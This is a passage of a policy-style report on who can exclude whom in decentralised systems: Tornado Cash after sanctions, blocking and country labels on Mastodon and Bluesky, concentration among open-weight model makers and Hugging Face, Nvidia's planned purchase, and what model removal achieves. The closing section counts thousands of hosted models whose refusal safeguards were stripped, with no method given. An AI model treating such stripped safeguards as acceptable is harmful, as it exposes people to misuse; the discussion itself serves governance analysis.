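Tornado Cash lost most of its users, although its transactions kept getting into blocks. Wahrstätter and colleagues counted 16,347 deposits and withdrawals in July 2022 and 1,630 in October, a drop of 90 per cent. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found drops of more than 90 per cent within a month on Ethereum and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. The New York Fed study found a smaller drop, 72 per cent, but it compared averages over much longer periods, including the service's early months, when it had few users.

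Filtered blocks can't explain this collapse. Most of it came before Ethereum's new system of builders and relays started, five weeks after the sanctions. In those weeks the most visible filtering was by Ethermine, which had 22 per cent of the computing power that then produced Ethereum's blocks. It cut its blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions from about 203 a day to 21. By the formula, losing 22 per cent of blocks adds a little over three seconds to the wait. Tornado Cash use also fell just as far on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which don't depend on Ethereum's relays.

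The more likely causes are closer to the user. The Tornado Cash website went offline almost immediately, and the public copy of its code on GitHub disappeared for a while, which made it harder to put up a replacement. Large wallets removed the service or showed warnings, some access services refused to forward its transactions, and some exchanges blocked transactions with Tornado Cash addresses. Infura had already blocked sanctioned users in March 2022. Many people were presumably also afraid of breaking the law, and the data can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of losing the website.

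The effect of pressure on an intermediary depends partly on who has to find the alternative. When a builder refuses a transaction, it stays in the mempool until another builder picks it up, and the user may never notice. When a website closes, users have to find another one or learn to send instructions to the program directly. This was possible throughout, and a few hundred transactions a week show that some people managed it, but most didn't.

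Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, had even more power. It controls the smart contract that records who owns USDC, and it can freeze any address in that contract. Circle froze all the USDC in Tornado Cash's pools, so the owners could no longer move it, even if a builder was willing to include their transactions. Nobody can freeze ether in this way, so the pools that held ether kept working.

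Blender.io, an ordinary company, fared worse than Tornado Cash. It offered a similar service for Bitcoin, but its operators held customers' money themselves. Customers deposited 351 bitcoin in the month before OFAC sanctioned it in May 2022. Wahrstätter and colleagues found no transactions afterwards, probably because the website had gone offline.

Cristodaro and colleagues followed Tornado Cash until June 2025, three months after the sanctions on it were lifted, and saw no clear recovery in its use. A privacy pool is unusually vulnerable to losing users because it hides each user among the others, so it provides less privacy as people leave. A downloaded AI model, by contrast, works just as well if nobody else uses it.

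The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions and lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues find that all but the largest-denomination pool held more on average after the sanctions than before. Cristodaro and colleagues' own table of deposits and withdrawals implies that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025, which fits better with Brownworth and colleagues' finding. It seems that many people stopped using the service but left their money there, or that a smaller group kept adding to it.

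How much money laundering the sanctions prevented is unknown. Cristodaro and colleagues counted only the official Tornado Cash programs, not copies of them, and couldn't see whether people had moved to private swaps or other services. They therefore couldn't tell a launderer who had switched to one of those from one who had given up.

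## Who can exclude whom on Mastodon and Bluesky?

Mastodon and Bluesky are social networks like Twitter (now X). Both run on open protocols, so in principle nobody has to own the whole network. Exclusion works differently on them than on Ethereum, where one willing builder could put a Tornado Cash transaction into the shared record. A post has to reach each reader through the server or app that reader uses, and any of these can refuse it.

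### Mastodon's servers

Mastodon is a program that anyone can install to start a server. People sign up on one server and can follow people on others. If Anna follows Ben, whose account is on another server, Anna's server subscribes to Ben's posts and shows them to her. The servers communicate through a protocol called ActivityPub, which other programs also use. The combined network, known as the fediverse, had more than 15 million users and 22,000 servers by the end of February 2025, according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025).

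A Mastodon server's administrator can block another server. The block keeps that server's posts from local users but has no effect elsewhere, and nobody can expel a server from the whole network. Administrators have much more power over their own users, because each account is hosted on one server. If that server shuts down, its users can lose their accounts and everything in them. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) followed 4,328 servers from April 2017 to July 2018 and found that about a fifth went offline for good.

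They found that the largest 5 per cent of servers had 90.6 per cent of the users. The paper's introduction instead puts almost half of the users on 10 per cent of the servers, and the two figures can't both be right. The largest 5 per cent still amounts to 216 of the 4,328 servers. Of the ten busiest servers, Pawoo.net had the most users, about 30,000, compared with 239,000 people whose posts the study collected.

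The companies that rented out the machines were more concentrated. Three hosting networks carried 62 per cent of all users. Amazon hosted 6 per cent of the servers but more than 30 per cent of users, because some of the biggest servers ran on it.

Raman and colleagues then simulated the loss of servers and hosting networks. They treated two servers as linked if a user on one followed a user on the other, and measured the largest group of servers that stayed connected. This group shrank steadily as they removed the biggest servers one by one. Removing whole hosting networks did more damage. The five networks with the most servers hosted 42 per cent of servers and 33.6 per cent of users. Removing them cut the largest connected group from 92 to 45 per cent of servers, and from 96 to 66 per cent of users.

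Almost all of the users lost in this drop, which Raman and colleagues call radical, had been on the machines that disappeared. Nearly all the remaining users could still reach one another. A hosting company could therefore take the servers it hosted offline, but doing so would barely have disconnected the rest.

Links between people were more fragile. When Raman and colleagues removed the 1 per cent of accounts with the most connections, the largest connected group fell from 99.95 to 26.38 per cent of users. On Twitter in 2011, that group still included 80 per cent of users after the top 10 per cent of accounts were removed. A Mastodon server with a few very popular accounts could therefore matter more than other servers of its size.

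Newer but less complete measurements suggest that the server mastodon.social has become much more important. *Federating Governance* (2026), which studied the rules of 6,660 Mastodon servers with data from August 2024, left out mastodon.social because it is the default and may not behave like the others. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) found that 63.1 per cent of 20,456 Mastodon users who had interacted with people on Threads, Meta's social network, were on mastodon.social. Those users are not a random sample, so the server's share of the whole network could be quite different. Willison's *Where is all of the fediverse?* reports an analysis which found that the companies Hetzner and OVH host a sizeable part of the fediverse. Both were already among the five networks with the most servers in 2018.

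### Bluesky's layers

Bluesky splits up the work that a Mastodon server does alone. The company Bluesky Social developed the AT Protocol for this purpose. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Graber, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as having several interchangeable providers for every part, with easy switching between them.

When someone writes a post on Bluesky, their app saves it on a personal data server. A relay collects new posts from all the data servers it connects to and publishes them as one public stream. A service called an AppView indexes the stream and answers requests from apps. Labelers also read the stream and attach labels such as "spam" or "hide", which apps can act on. A public directory records where each account's data is stored and which cryptographic key signs it, so an account can move to another data server without losing its identity.

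| Part | What its operator can do | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Data server | Refuse to host an account | Move the account to another host |
| Relay | Stop collecting from a data server | Use another relay, or read the data server directly |
| AppView | Leave an account or post out of its index | Use an app with another AppView |
| Labeler | Label something for hiding | Use an app that ignores the label |
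| App | Hide content or turn away users | Use another app |
| Identity directory | Refuse to record a change to an account | Copies help people look accounts up, but can't easily replace it for changes |

*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes the choice of what a relay collects as the protocol's "federation control point", and notes that this choice is a setting, not part of the design. A relay's operator can change the setting at any time, and operators of rival relays can change theirs.

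In practice almost everyone has used the company's own version of each part. According to a November 2024 article shared by the forum user Blaze, 99 per cent of users depended entirely on Bluesky's infrastructure. That share gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 9,801 out of a possible 10,000. The website Are We Decentralized Yet? keeps a running index of where accounts are stored on both networks. It counts all of Bluesky's data servers as one because the same company controls them. Its comparison is rough because it uses monthly active users for the fediverse but everyone active since about November 2023 for Bluesky.

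Alternatives have appeared since. Bluesky's *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* reported in October 2025 that Blacksky, an independent project, was running a relay for the full network and working on its own AppView. Another full AppView, Zeppelin, had already shut down. Bluesky's own app fell from 22.1 million monthly users in late 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*, while Blacksky and a European project called Eurosky grew. Control of the identity directory is also moving from Bluesky to a Swiss association. Only one of the association's five board members is from Bluesky, according to FediForum's *AT Protocol* (2026).

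An attack on 16 April 2026 took down Bluesky's website, app and feeds for more than 13 hours. *AppView-less Does Not Mean Decentralized* (Nighthaven, 2026) reports that Red Dwarf, a Bluesky app that does without an AppView, also failed, while Leaflet, a different app on the same protocol, kept working. Spreading out the stored data was not enough to keep the network usable, because much still depended on the company.

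### Is Bluesky decentralised?

In *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024), Christine Lemmer-Webber, who worked on ActivityPub, concluded that Bluesky was "not meaningfully decentralized". Her argument starts with how each network moves posts. A Mastodon server receives only posts from accounts its users follow, so a small server has little to store. Bluesky's design is built around an AppView that keeps a copy of the whole network, which was more than 5 terabytes at the time (Willison, 2024). This allows features such as complete search, but it favours whoever can pay for large machines.

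Bryan Newbold, an engineer at Bluesky, agreed with part of this in *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization*. He described the network as "a single gigantic heap" of public data, with each app offering a view of it, and conceded that "federation" wasn't the best word for Bluesky to emphasise.

Much of the remaining disagreement was over definitions. Lemmer-Webber defined a decentralised system as one that spreads power so that nobody holds special power at the centre. Newbold used the definition from Mark Nottingham's RFC on centralisation, which follows the engineer Paul Baran in 1964 in saying that "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". Lemmer-Webber accepted that Bluesky meets this definition but found the definition incredibly weak.

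Newbold's definition is about whether people could leave, and Blacksky's relay is decent evidence that they can. But Lemmer-Webber's definition is probably more useful for working out who can exclude whom today, because a rival service protects only the people who have moved to it.

Mastodon has a centre too, though it is less visible. *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power*, an article in Fediverse Report, a newsletter about both networks, pointed out that Mastodon apps rely on an interface that belongs to Mastodon and isn't part of ActivityPub. Ricci, who runs the concentration index, likewise finds the fediverse more centralised in its software, where Mastodon is dominant.

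### Gab

Apple and Google had removed Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, from their app stores. Mastodon apps were still in the stores, and they let people log in to any server that offers Mastodon's interface. Gab therefore replaced its own code with a modified copy of Mastodon's, finishing the move on 4 July 2019. *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* (Rochko, 2019) describes this as a way round the ban. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, opposed the move but could not stop it, because the software's licence lets anyone use the code if they publish their changes under the same licence.

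The people who ran servers and apps could still block Gab. Most servers in the fediverse blocked its domains, according to Mastodon. Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) reports that Rochko said every administrator he knew had done so, and said of Gab, "Essentially, they're isolated." Four of the six main apps on Mastodon's homepage also blocked Gab in some way. Tusky and Toot!, for example, blocked logins to it.

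Mastodon servers didn't have to coordinate to block Gab, and their blocks worked better than partial filtering on Ethereum, which only delayed transactions. Each server's block works regardless of what other servers do, so if servers with 80 per cent of Mastodon's users block Gab, those users receive none of its posts.

But the blocks only separated Gab from users on other servers. Gab ran its own servers and website, so its members could keep talking to one another. Surf Wiki gives estimates of 100,000 active users and 5 million accounts in 2022. It is hard to tell how much the isolation hurt Gab, which seems to have wanted Mastodon's apps more than its users.

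### The accounts Bluesky hid in Turkey

In spring 2025, users in Turkey began moving from X to Bluesky because the government was demanding that X block accounts. By 5 April, Turkish courts had also ordered blocks on 44 Bluesky accounts, all of which were still visible in the country. Bluesky then set up a labeler for Turkey, which hid 18 accounts and 2 posts between 14 and 17 April, according to Fediverse Report's *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*.

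Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Bluesky restricts access to 72 accounts in Turkey amid government pressure* explains that Bluesky itself had hidden 13 accounts and one post. The other 59 accounts in the widely reported figure of 72, which came from the Turkish free-expression group İFÖD, were ones that courts had ordered internet providers to block. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, later found hiding labels on 25 accounts and 6 posts in the Turkish labeler's public record. The counts of 13, 18 and 25 probably differ because they cover different periods.

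Singh and colleagues found similar labelers for Germany, Brazil, India and Russia, though the last two had issued no labels. Bluesky's app applies each one to anyone who connects from that country, and users cannot turn it off. Users can often choose whether to see content that carries the company's ordinary labels.

Other apps on the protocol still gave access to the hidden accounts. Sedat Kapanoğlu, a software developer, asked people in Turkey to try them, and they could see the accounts in Skychat and Openvibe, Tech Issues Today reports. A label is a note attached to an account, and these apps had not added the code to act on the Turkish labels. TechCrunch's *Government censorship comes to Bluesky, but not its third-party apps … yet* (2025) called this a loophole, and the title suggests that it might not last. Nobody seems to have counted how many people in Turkey used it, and it did not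 help those who kept using the official app and didn't know that accounts were hidden.

### Bluesky's withdrawal from Mississippi

In August 2025 Bluesky blocked internet addresses in Mississippi rather than comply with a state law that requires social platforms to verify every user's age and get a parent's permission before a minor opens an account. The law had just taken effect, and the Supreme Court had declined to pause it, as MediaPost's *Bluesky Blocks Mississippi Users* reports. Fines could reach $10,000 per account, according to Particle News' *Bluesky Blocks Access in Mississippi as State Age-Verification Law Takes Effect*. In *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law*, Bluesky objected that it would have to collect sensitive information from everyone and keep track of which users were children. Because of how mobile carriers route traffic, the block also shut out some people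 in other states.

The company stressed that the block covered only its own app and that other apps on the protocol could respond differently. It is less clear whether those apps worked in Mississippi than in Turkey, because nobody seems to have published a test. A resident could presumably have logged in through another app, unless Bluesky also refused connections to the data server that held the account. People outside the state could still see posts by Mississippi users.

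Bluesky later reopened to adults in Mississippi who prove their age with a credit card, a photo ID or part of their social security number. Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults* found that the larger platforms still had no age checks of the kind the law requires. Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X would not say whether they were working on any. A teenager who couldn't use Bluesky could therefore use a much bigger network without needing another app on the same protocol.

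### Removal from view and removal from the network

An intermediary can hide something from most people without removing it from the network. Other servers hid Gab from their users, and Bluesky hid some accounts from people in Turkey and later its whole app from people in Mississippi. In all three cases, the posts stayed on the machines that stored them, and anyone with another way to reach them could still read them.

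How far this protects people depends on whether another route exists. Blacksky ran its own data server and app, but for a while it relied on Bluesky's AppView. When Bluesky took down the account of Link, a Blacksky user, he could not see his own posts on Blacksky for almost a day. Bluesky later banned the journalist Sarah Kendzior, and *Aligning Profit and People* shows one of her posts still visible on Blacksky.

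Deleting an account takes more power than hiding it. On Mastodon, the administrator of the home server can delete an account, though other servers may keep copies of its posts. On Bluesky, the company that runs the data server can delete an account, and for nearly all users that company has also run the app. AT Protocol's *Introducing Hubble* describes a public mirror meant to make deletion less final. Someone whose host disappears could download their posts from Hubble and restore them elsewhere. Hubble will also erase whatever users delete themselves, but Bluesky's stream is public, and other people who have copied it may keep those posts.

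## How few companies make and distribute open models?

Thousands of companies and hobbyists publish open-weight models, mostly through one website, Hugging Face. No company is as central to open-weight AI as the company behind Bluesky was to its network, where it wrote the protocol and then ran nearly every part. Since 2021, downloads have spread across many more developers, but Hugging Face has remained the main place to get a model. It has now agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors.

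### Who makes the models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks weekly downloads from Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, and the paper uses the site's internal logs, which are more precise than its public counts. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the public count goes up whenever a computer requests certain files, and many of those requests come from automated systems. For example, the software tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download a small, old Meta model that hardly anyone uses.

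Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per model per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site, which accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 per cent of the total. For most comparisons they also ignored downloads of models that were more than a year old at the time, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

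Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the hundred largest developers had more than 90 per cent. Most of the models were small and helped software search or sort text. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, thousands of people began to publish their own variants of it. Developers outside the top twenty increased their share of downloads from about 20 to more than 50 per cent. Among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69 per cent in the years up to 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

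Between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 per cent. DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent, an account called comfy had 5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen team had 4.6. The ten largest accounts contribute 463 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and all the others can add at most about 100, so the total is well below the 1,000 points at which moderate concentration begins.

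The index's starting point is less certain. Longpre and colleagues put it at about 3,000 for countries and 6,000 for developers in 2021, but they probably swapped the two figures. An index of 6,000 requires one developer to have at least 60 per cent of downloads, and the three largest developers together had no more than that.

The recent figure also makes developers look less concentrated than they are, because lmstudio-community and comfy don't train models. They convert and compress other developers' models for particular programs, such as LM Studio. Together with mlx-community, which does the same for Apple computers, they had more than 22 per cent of downloads in the most recent year. A DeepSeek model downloaded from lmstudio-community doesn't count towards DeepSeek's share. DeepSeek's and Qwen's own accounts had 14 per cent between them, and their share would be higher if it included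 repackaged copies.

These repackagers influence which models people can run on ordinary computers. But they probably can't hold a model back for long, because anyone with the original file and the conversion software can repackage it.

Concentration among models, developers and countries fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeated the analysis twice, once with no age limit on models and once with a six-month limit, and found the same pattern both times.

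Downloads are nonetheless a poor guide to the models that matter most for misuse. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. In the sample of popular models, text generators made up only a fifth of downloads that year. The data also leave out models that were no longer public when the researchers collected the data, so any dangerous model that Hugging Face had already removed would be missing, however popular it had been.

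### How large is China's share?

Estimates of China's share of open-model downloads vary widely. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models had accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as the twelve months from February 2025 and the American share as 36.5 per cent. Longpre and colleagues had earlier found 17.1 per cent for China and 15.8 per cent for the United States. The Decoder's breakdown of data from the same project put China at 44.2 per cent. MoClaw, a software vendor, looked at the 1,000 most downloaded models in 2026 and attributed 24.1 per cent of downloads to "Eastern" organisations, including mlx-community.

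| Source | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% | Models under a year old, August 2024 to August 2025, credited to the account that published the file |
| MoClaw | 24.1% ("Eastern") | – | The 1,000 most downloaded models, 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | All downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 |
| The Decoder | 44.2% | 27.9% | Popular new models, 2025, by the model's origin |

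Much of the gap probably comes from repackaged models. In Longpre and colleagues' count, individual users and online groups without a home country had 57.6 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face's figures leave only 22.5 per cent for everyone outside China and the United States, so Hugging Face presumably credited many of their uploads to the original developer's country. Repeated downloads may also contribute to the gap. The Decoder's table adds up to about 6 billion downloads, nearly three times what Longpre and colleagues counted over five years.

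If that explanation is right, the 41 per cent is the better measure of whose models people run, since a compressed copy of Qwen behaves much like Qwen whoever publishes it. The 17 per cent is more useful for working out who publishes the files and could therefore take them down.

Alibaba now looks like the largest single source. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the company's open-weight models reached 3 billion downloads in six months, though this total can't be compared with Longpre and colleagues' filtered total. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 derived from Google's. In the first seven months of 2026, people published about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

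### How many developers are near the frontier?

Most of those derivatives matter little for safety because they add nothing to what the original model can do. The number of developers who publish very capable models matters more, and it is small. Four Chinese companies stand out in CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026): Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model ranked first on one leaderboard for programming web interfaces, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's closed Fable 5. One leaderboard is weak evidence, but Fortune (2026) also describes K3 as a rival to the leading American models at a much lower cost.

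American developers also publish open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma, and OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2. In March, Hugging Face called it a "defining question of 2026" whether these could match the adoption of Qwen and DeepSeek. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying in August that Chinese labs were "clearly dominating" open models because they build on each other's work, while American labs work in silos. Stan adds that this is a convenient view for a company that makes its money from open models.

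Some developers seem to be moving away from open releases. Meta's Llama models did a lot to popularize open weights, but by September 2026 Fortune (2026) was listing Meta among the "closed-source AI heavyweights". In July, people were using a preview of Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model through the company's paid plan, and CloudRift recommended the older Qwen 3.6 for running at home. A company can keep publishing smaller models while selling access to its best one, and its download numbers might not show the change. Others have become more open. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models or other projects in 2025, and MiniMax also moved from closed to open releases.

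A developer can prevent all copying of a model by not publishing it, and nobody can stop the copying after release. How much harm this prevents depends on what else is available. If Moonshot had not published K3, someone who wanted to misuse it could have used the best model from DeepSeek or Z.ai instead. Withholding K3 would have denied them only its advantage over that model, and only until another developer published something as good. A government with authority over all four companies could prevent more harm than any one of them could alone.

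China's government may be about to use that authority. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and that open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

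These rules can't restrict Kimi K3, because people have already downloaded it. For a new model on the list, publishing the weights on an American website would presumably count as an export, so officials could examine the model before anyone had a copy. It is unclear how strict they would be. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but it also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Because the draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, it might encourage Chinese companies to sell access to their best models instead of publishing them. The companies could then still see and refuse harmful requests.

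American companies have worried about restrictions from Washington. Fortune reported that Delangue and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed a letter in 2026, along with more than twenty other companies, urging the government to support open models.

### Hugging Face and its alternatives

Hugging Face's share of distribution is hard to estimate, because nobody seems to have published comparable download counts for all the hubs. But a share above about 42 per cent would be enough by itself to put the market over the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration. Hugging Face seems likely to have that much, since Longpre and colleagues call it the primary global platform for open-weight models. The site grew from 13 million users in 2025 to more than 18 million in September 2026, when Huang wrote that more than 200,000 companies were using it.

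The nearest equivalent to Hugging Face is Alibaba's ModelScope. It matters most in mainland China, where Hugging Face became inaccessible in 2023 and people turned to ModelScope or to mirrors, which are sites that distribute copies of Hugging Face's files. GitHub, the biggest site for sharing code, doesn't suit large models because it rejects ordinary files of more than 100 megabytes, and even a language model small enough for a laptop takes up several gigabytes. Developers' websites generally host only the developers' own models, so a hobbyist usually can't share a new variant there.

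Someone who only wants to download a well-known model can easily switch to another site, but developers who publish models have more to lose by moving. Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the storage for Ai2's models and datasets, to nearly two petabytes, and lifting the usual limits on download speed. To leave, Ai2 would have to find another host and get its users to follow, and copying two petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes more than 18 days. Much software also fetches models from Hugging Face by name, so a developer that moved would break other people's programs unless those people changed their code.

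Many platforms can discourage creators by cutting off their income, as YouTube can with advertising revenue, but Hugging Face can't. Eric Hartford, who created the popular open-weight model Dolphin, told Fortune (2026) that the site never found a way for creators to make money from their work. Hugging Face can only restrict or remove a model, or close the creator's account.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

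Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at roughly $150 million, so the price is about 86 times revenue. Estrada concludes that Nvidia is paying more for Hugging Face's position in open AI than for its current business. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme.

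Nvidia had already invested in Hugging Face in 2023, when the company was worth $4.5 billion, and Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from it in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) points out that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which compete with Nvidia in chips, also backed Hugging Face's latest funding round. These three will therefore receive part of the purchase price, but Nvidia alone will own a hub in which several chip makers had held stakes.

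Fortune gives a plausible motive for Nvidia. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been major Nvidia customers, but all are developing their own chips. Most companies that run open models don't make chips, so Nvidia benefits if there are plenty of good open models. This is also the best reason to believe Nvidia will keep the site open.

Nvidia and Huang have made four promises about Hugging Face:

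- It will remain an open platform for everyone in AI.
- Model makers and users can go on uploading and downloading what they choose.
- It will continue to support other companies' chips.
- Nobody will have to use Nvidia's processors to build on it or to deploy models through it.

*NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026) tracks whether the promises are kept. It found the first three in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. It treats the fourth as a personal statement by Huang, but that promise is also in Nvidia's announcement.

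The promises have no end date and give users and rival companies no obvious way to enforce them. They also allow Hugging Face to favour Nvidia's processors without requiring them, for example by making them the default or listing models that run best on them first. EconoTimes writes that Hugging Face would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware, but the wording of the four promises doesn't go that far. The promises don't cover data either, and a chip maker could probably learn a good deal about its customers and competitors from Hugging Face's download records.

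The most important omission for safety is what the site will refuse to host. Read literally, the second promise would stop Hugging Face from removing any model, although it already removes some. Huang said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation but did not explain how. It is therefore hard to predict whether the site would become stricter or more lenient under Nvidia.

Reuters reported on 28 October that Justice Department officials looking into Nvidia's Hugging Face deal want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals (cited in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Reuters relied on two unnamed people, but CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*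 (2026). The department declined to comment.

The usual concentration test would not flag this merger, because Nvidia has little business as a model hub and buying one would barely change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The concern is that a company with most of one layer would own a service its rivals need in another. The 2023 merger guidelines treat that concern separately, and it can't be resolved with a single number.

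Nvidia's other interests make the question more pressing. Huang says Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia would also employ the core team of llama.cpp. It has a stake in Reflection AI, which makes open models, and has been in talks about a larger investment or a takeover. It also paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip company Groq and hired Groq's top executives, and the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had arranged that deal to avoid a merger review. The department has an older investigation into how Nvidia sells its chips, and France has its own investigation.

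On 11 November, Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of Huang, who had made the promises, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported two days later that Delangue had reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI amid uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy. The board then reinstated Huang, who returned to work on 1 December. As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

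### Are the developers or the hub chokepoints?

A developer near the frontier passes all three tests for a chokepoint only before it releases a model. Until then, others can get the model only through the developer or by stealing the weights, and the developer can test it for dangerous abilities and withhold it.

Even before release, a developer controls only its own model, so people who want an equally capable one can wait for another developer to release it. That wait may last months, which could be long enough to fix some of the weaknesses that the withheld model would have been used to exploit, but it gets shorter as more developers reach the same level. On Ethereum, by comparison, a transaction that one builder refused usually waited less than a minute for a willing builder.

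Hugging Face carries enough traffic to be a chokepoint, and it can see and refuse uploads and downloads, but it is easy to bypass. A publisher can put the same model file on another site, and anyone who learns the address can download it there, whereas an email can reach a Gmail inbox only through Google. Hugging Face has the most control over people who don't yet know which model they want, because they are likely to choose from what its search shows them.

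## What happens when a model hub removes a model?

Removing a model from a hub doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded, but it can prevent harm if the people who would have misused the model don't look for another copy or don't find one. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face and Civitai, and it mainly concerns language models that no longer refuse requests and image models that make sexual pictures of real people.

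### The tools of a hub

A hub has milder tools than deletion. It can gate a model, sometimes only by asking visitors to accept conditions, or attach a warning, such as Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label. It can also leave a model out of search results, which hides it from anyone without the link, and scan files for malicious code.

Requiring users to click "accept" before they can download a model stops few people, though it gives the hub a record of which accounts got access. Warnings and search rankings help only if the hub knows what a file is for, and often it doesn't. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced harmful image models to 942 repositories (project folders) on Hugging Face. About 80 per cent of these had a missing or empty description, and fewer than 12 per cent carried the warning label. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad models, but users can't easily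 do that if they can't tell what a model does.

### Why a model is hard to judge

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) why hubs have a harder job than sites that moderate photographs or posts. A moderator can see what is wrong with a photograph by looking at it. A model is harder to judge because it is partly content and partly a tool. It can reproduce material from its training data or a particular person's face, and it can also do many things that its maker never considered.

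Gorwa and Veale distinguish between the use an uploader intended for a model, the use people have actually made of it, and the uses it could have. Each is a weak basis for a removal rule. Uploaders can be vague about what they intended. Actual use mostly happens on other people's computers, where the hub can't see it. If a potential harmful use were enough to justify removal, a hub would have to remove almost every capable model, since one that can repair a security flaw can usually also explain how to exploit it.

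In 2022 the machine-learning YouTuber Yannic Kilcher created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open language model on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and let it post there. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. Kilcher pointed out that it did better than the original model on a test of truthfulness. A researcher could have used it to study hate speech, and someone else could have used it to flood a forum with abuse, but Hugging Face could not have determined from the file which of them was downloading it.

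### Malware

Malicious code is much easier to judge. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so a download can infect a computer just as a bad email attachment can. A malware scan in November 2026 covered about 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face and found infected files in five, or about one in 650,000. Scanners mostly detect malware that has already been identified, so the true number may be higher, but known malware is evidently rare there.

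Hugging Face has a strong commercial reason to keep malware off its hub, because the victims would be its own users. Removal also works unusually well against malware, because people who download an infected model don't want the infection and won't look for it on another site, as people who want a model without refusals might.

### Models without refusals

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags showing that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That was about 0.2 per cent of the site's 2.9 million models. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the true number was probably higher.

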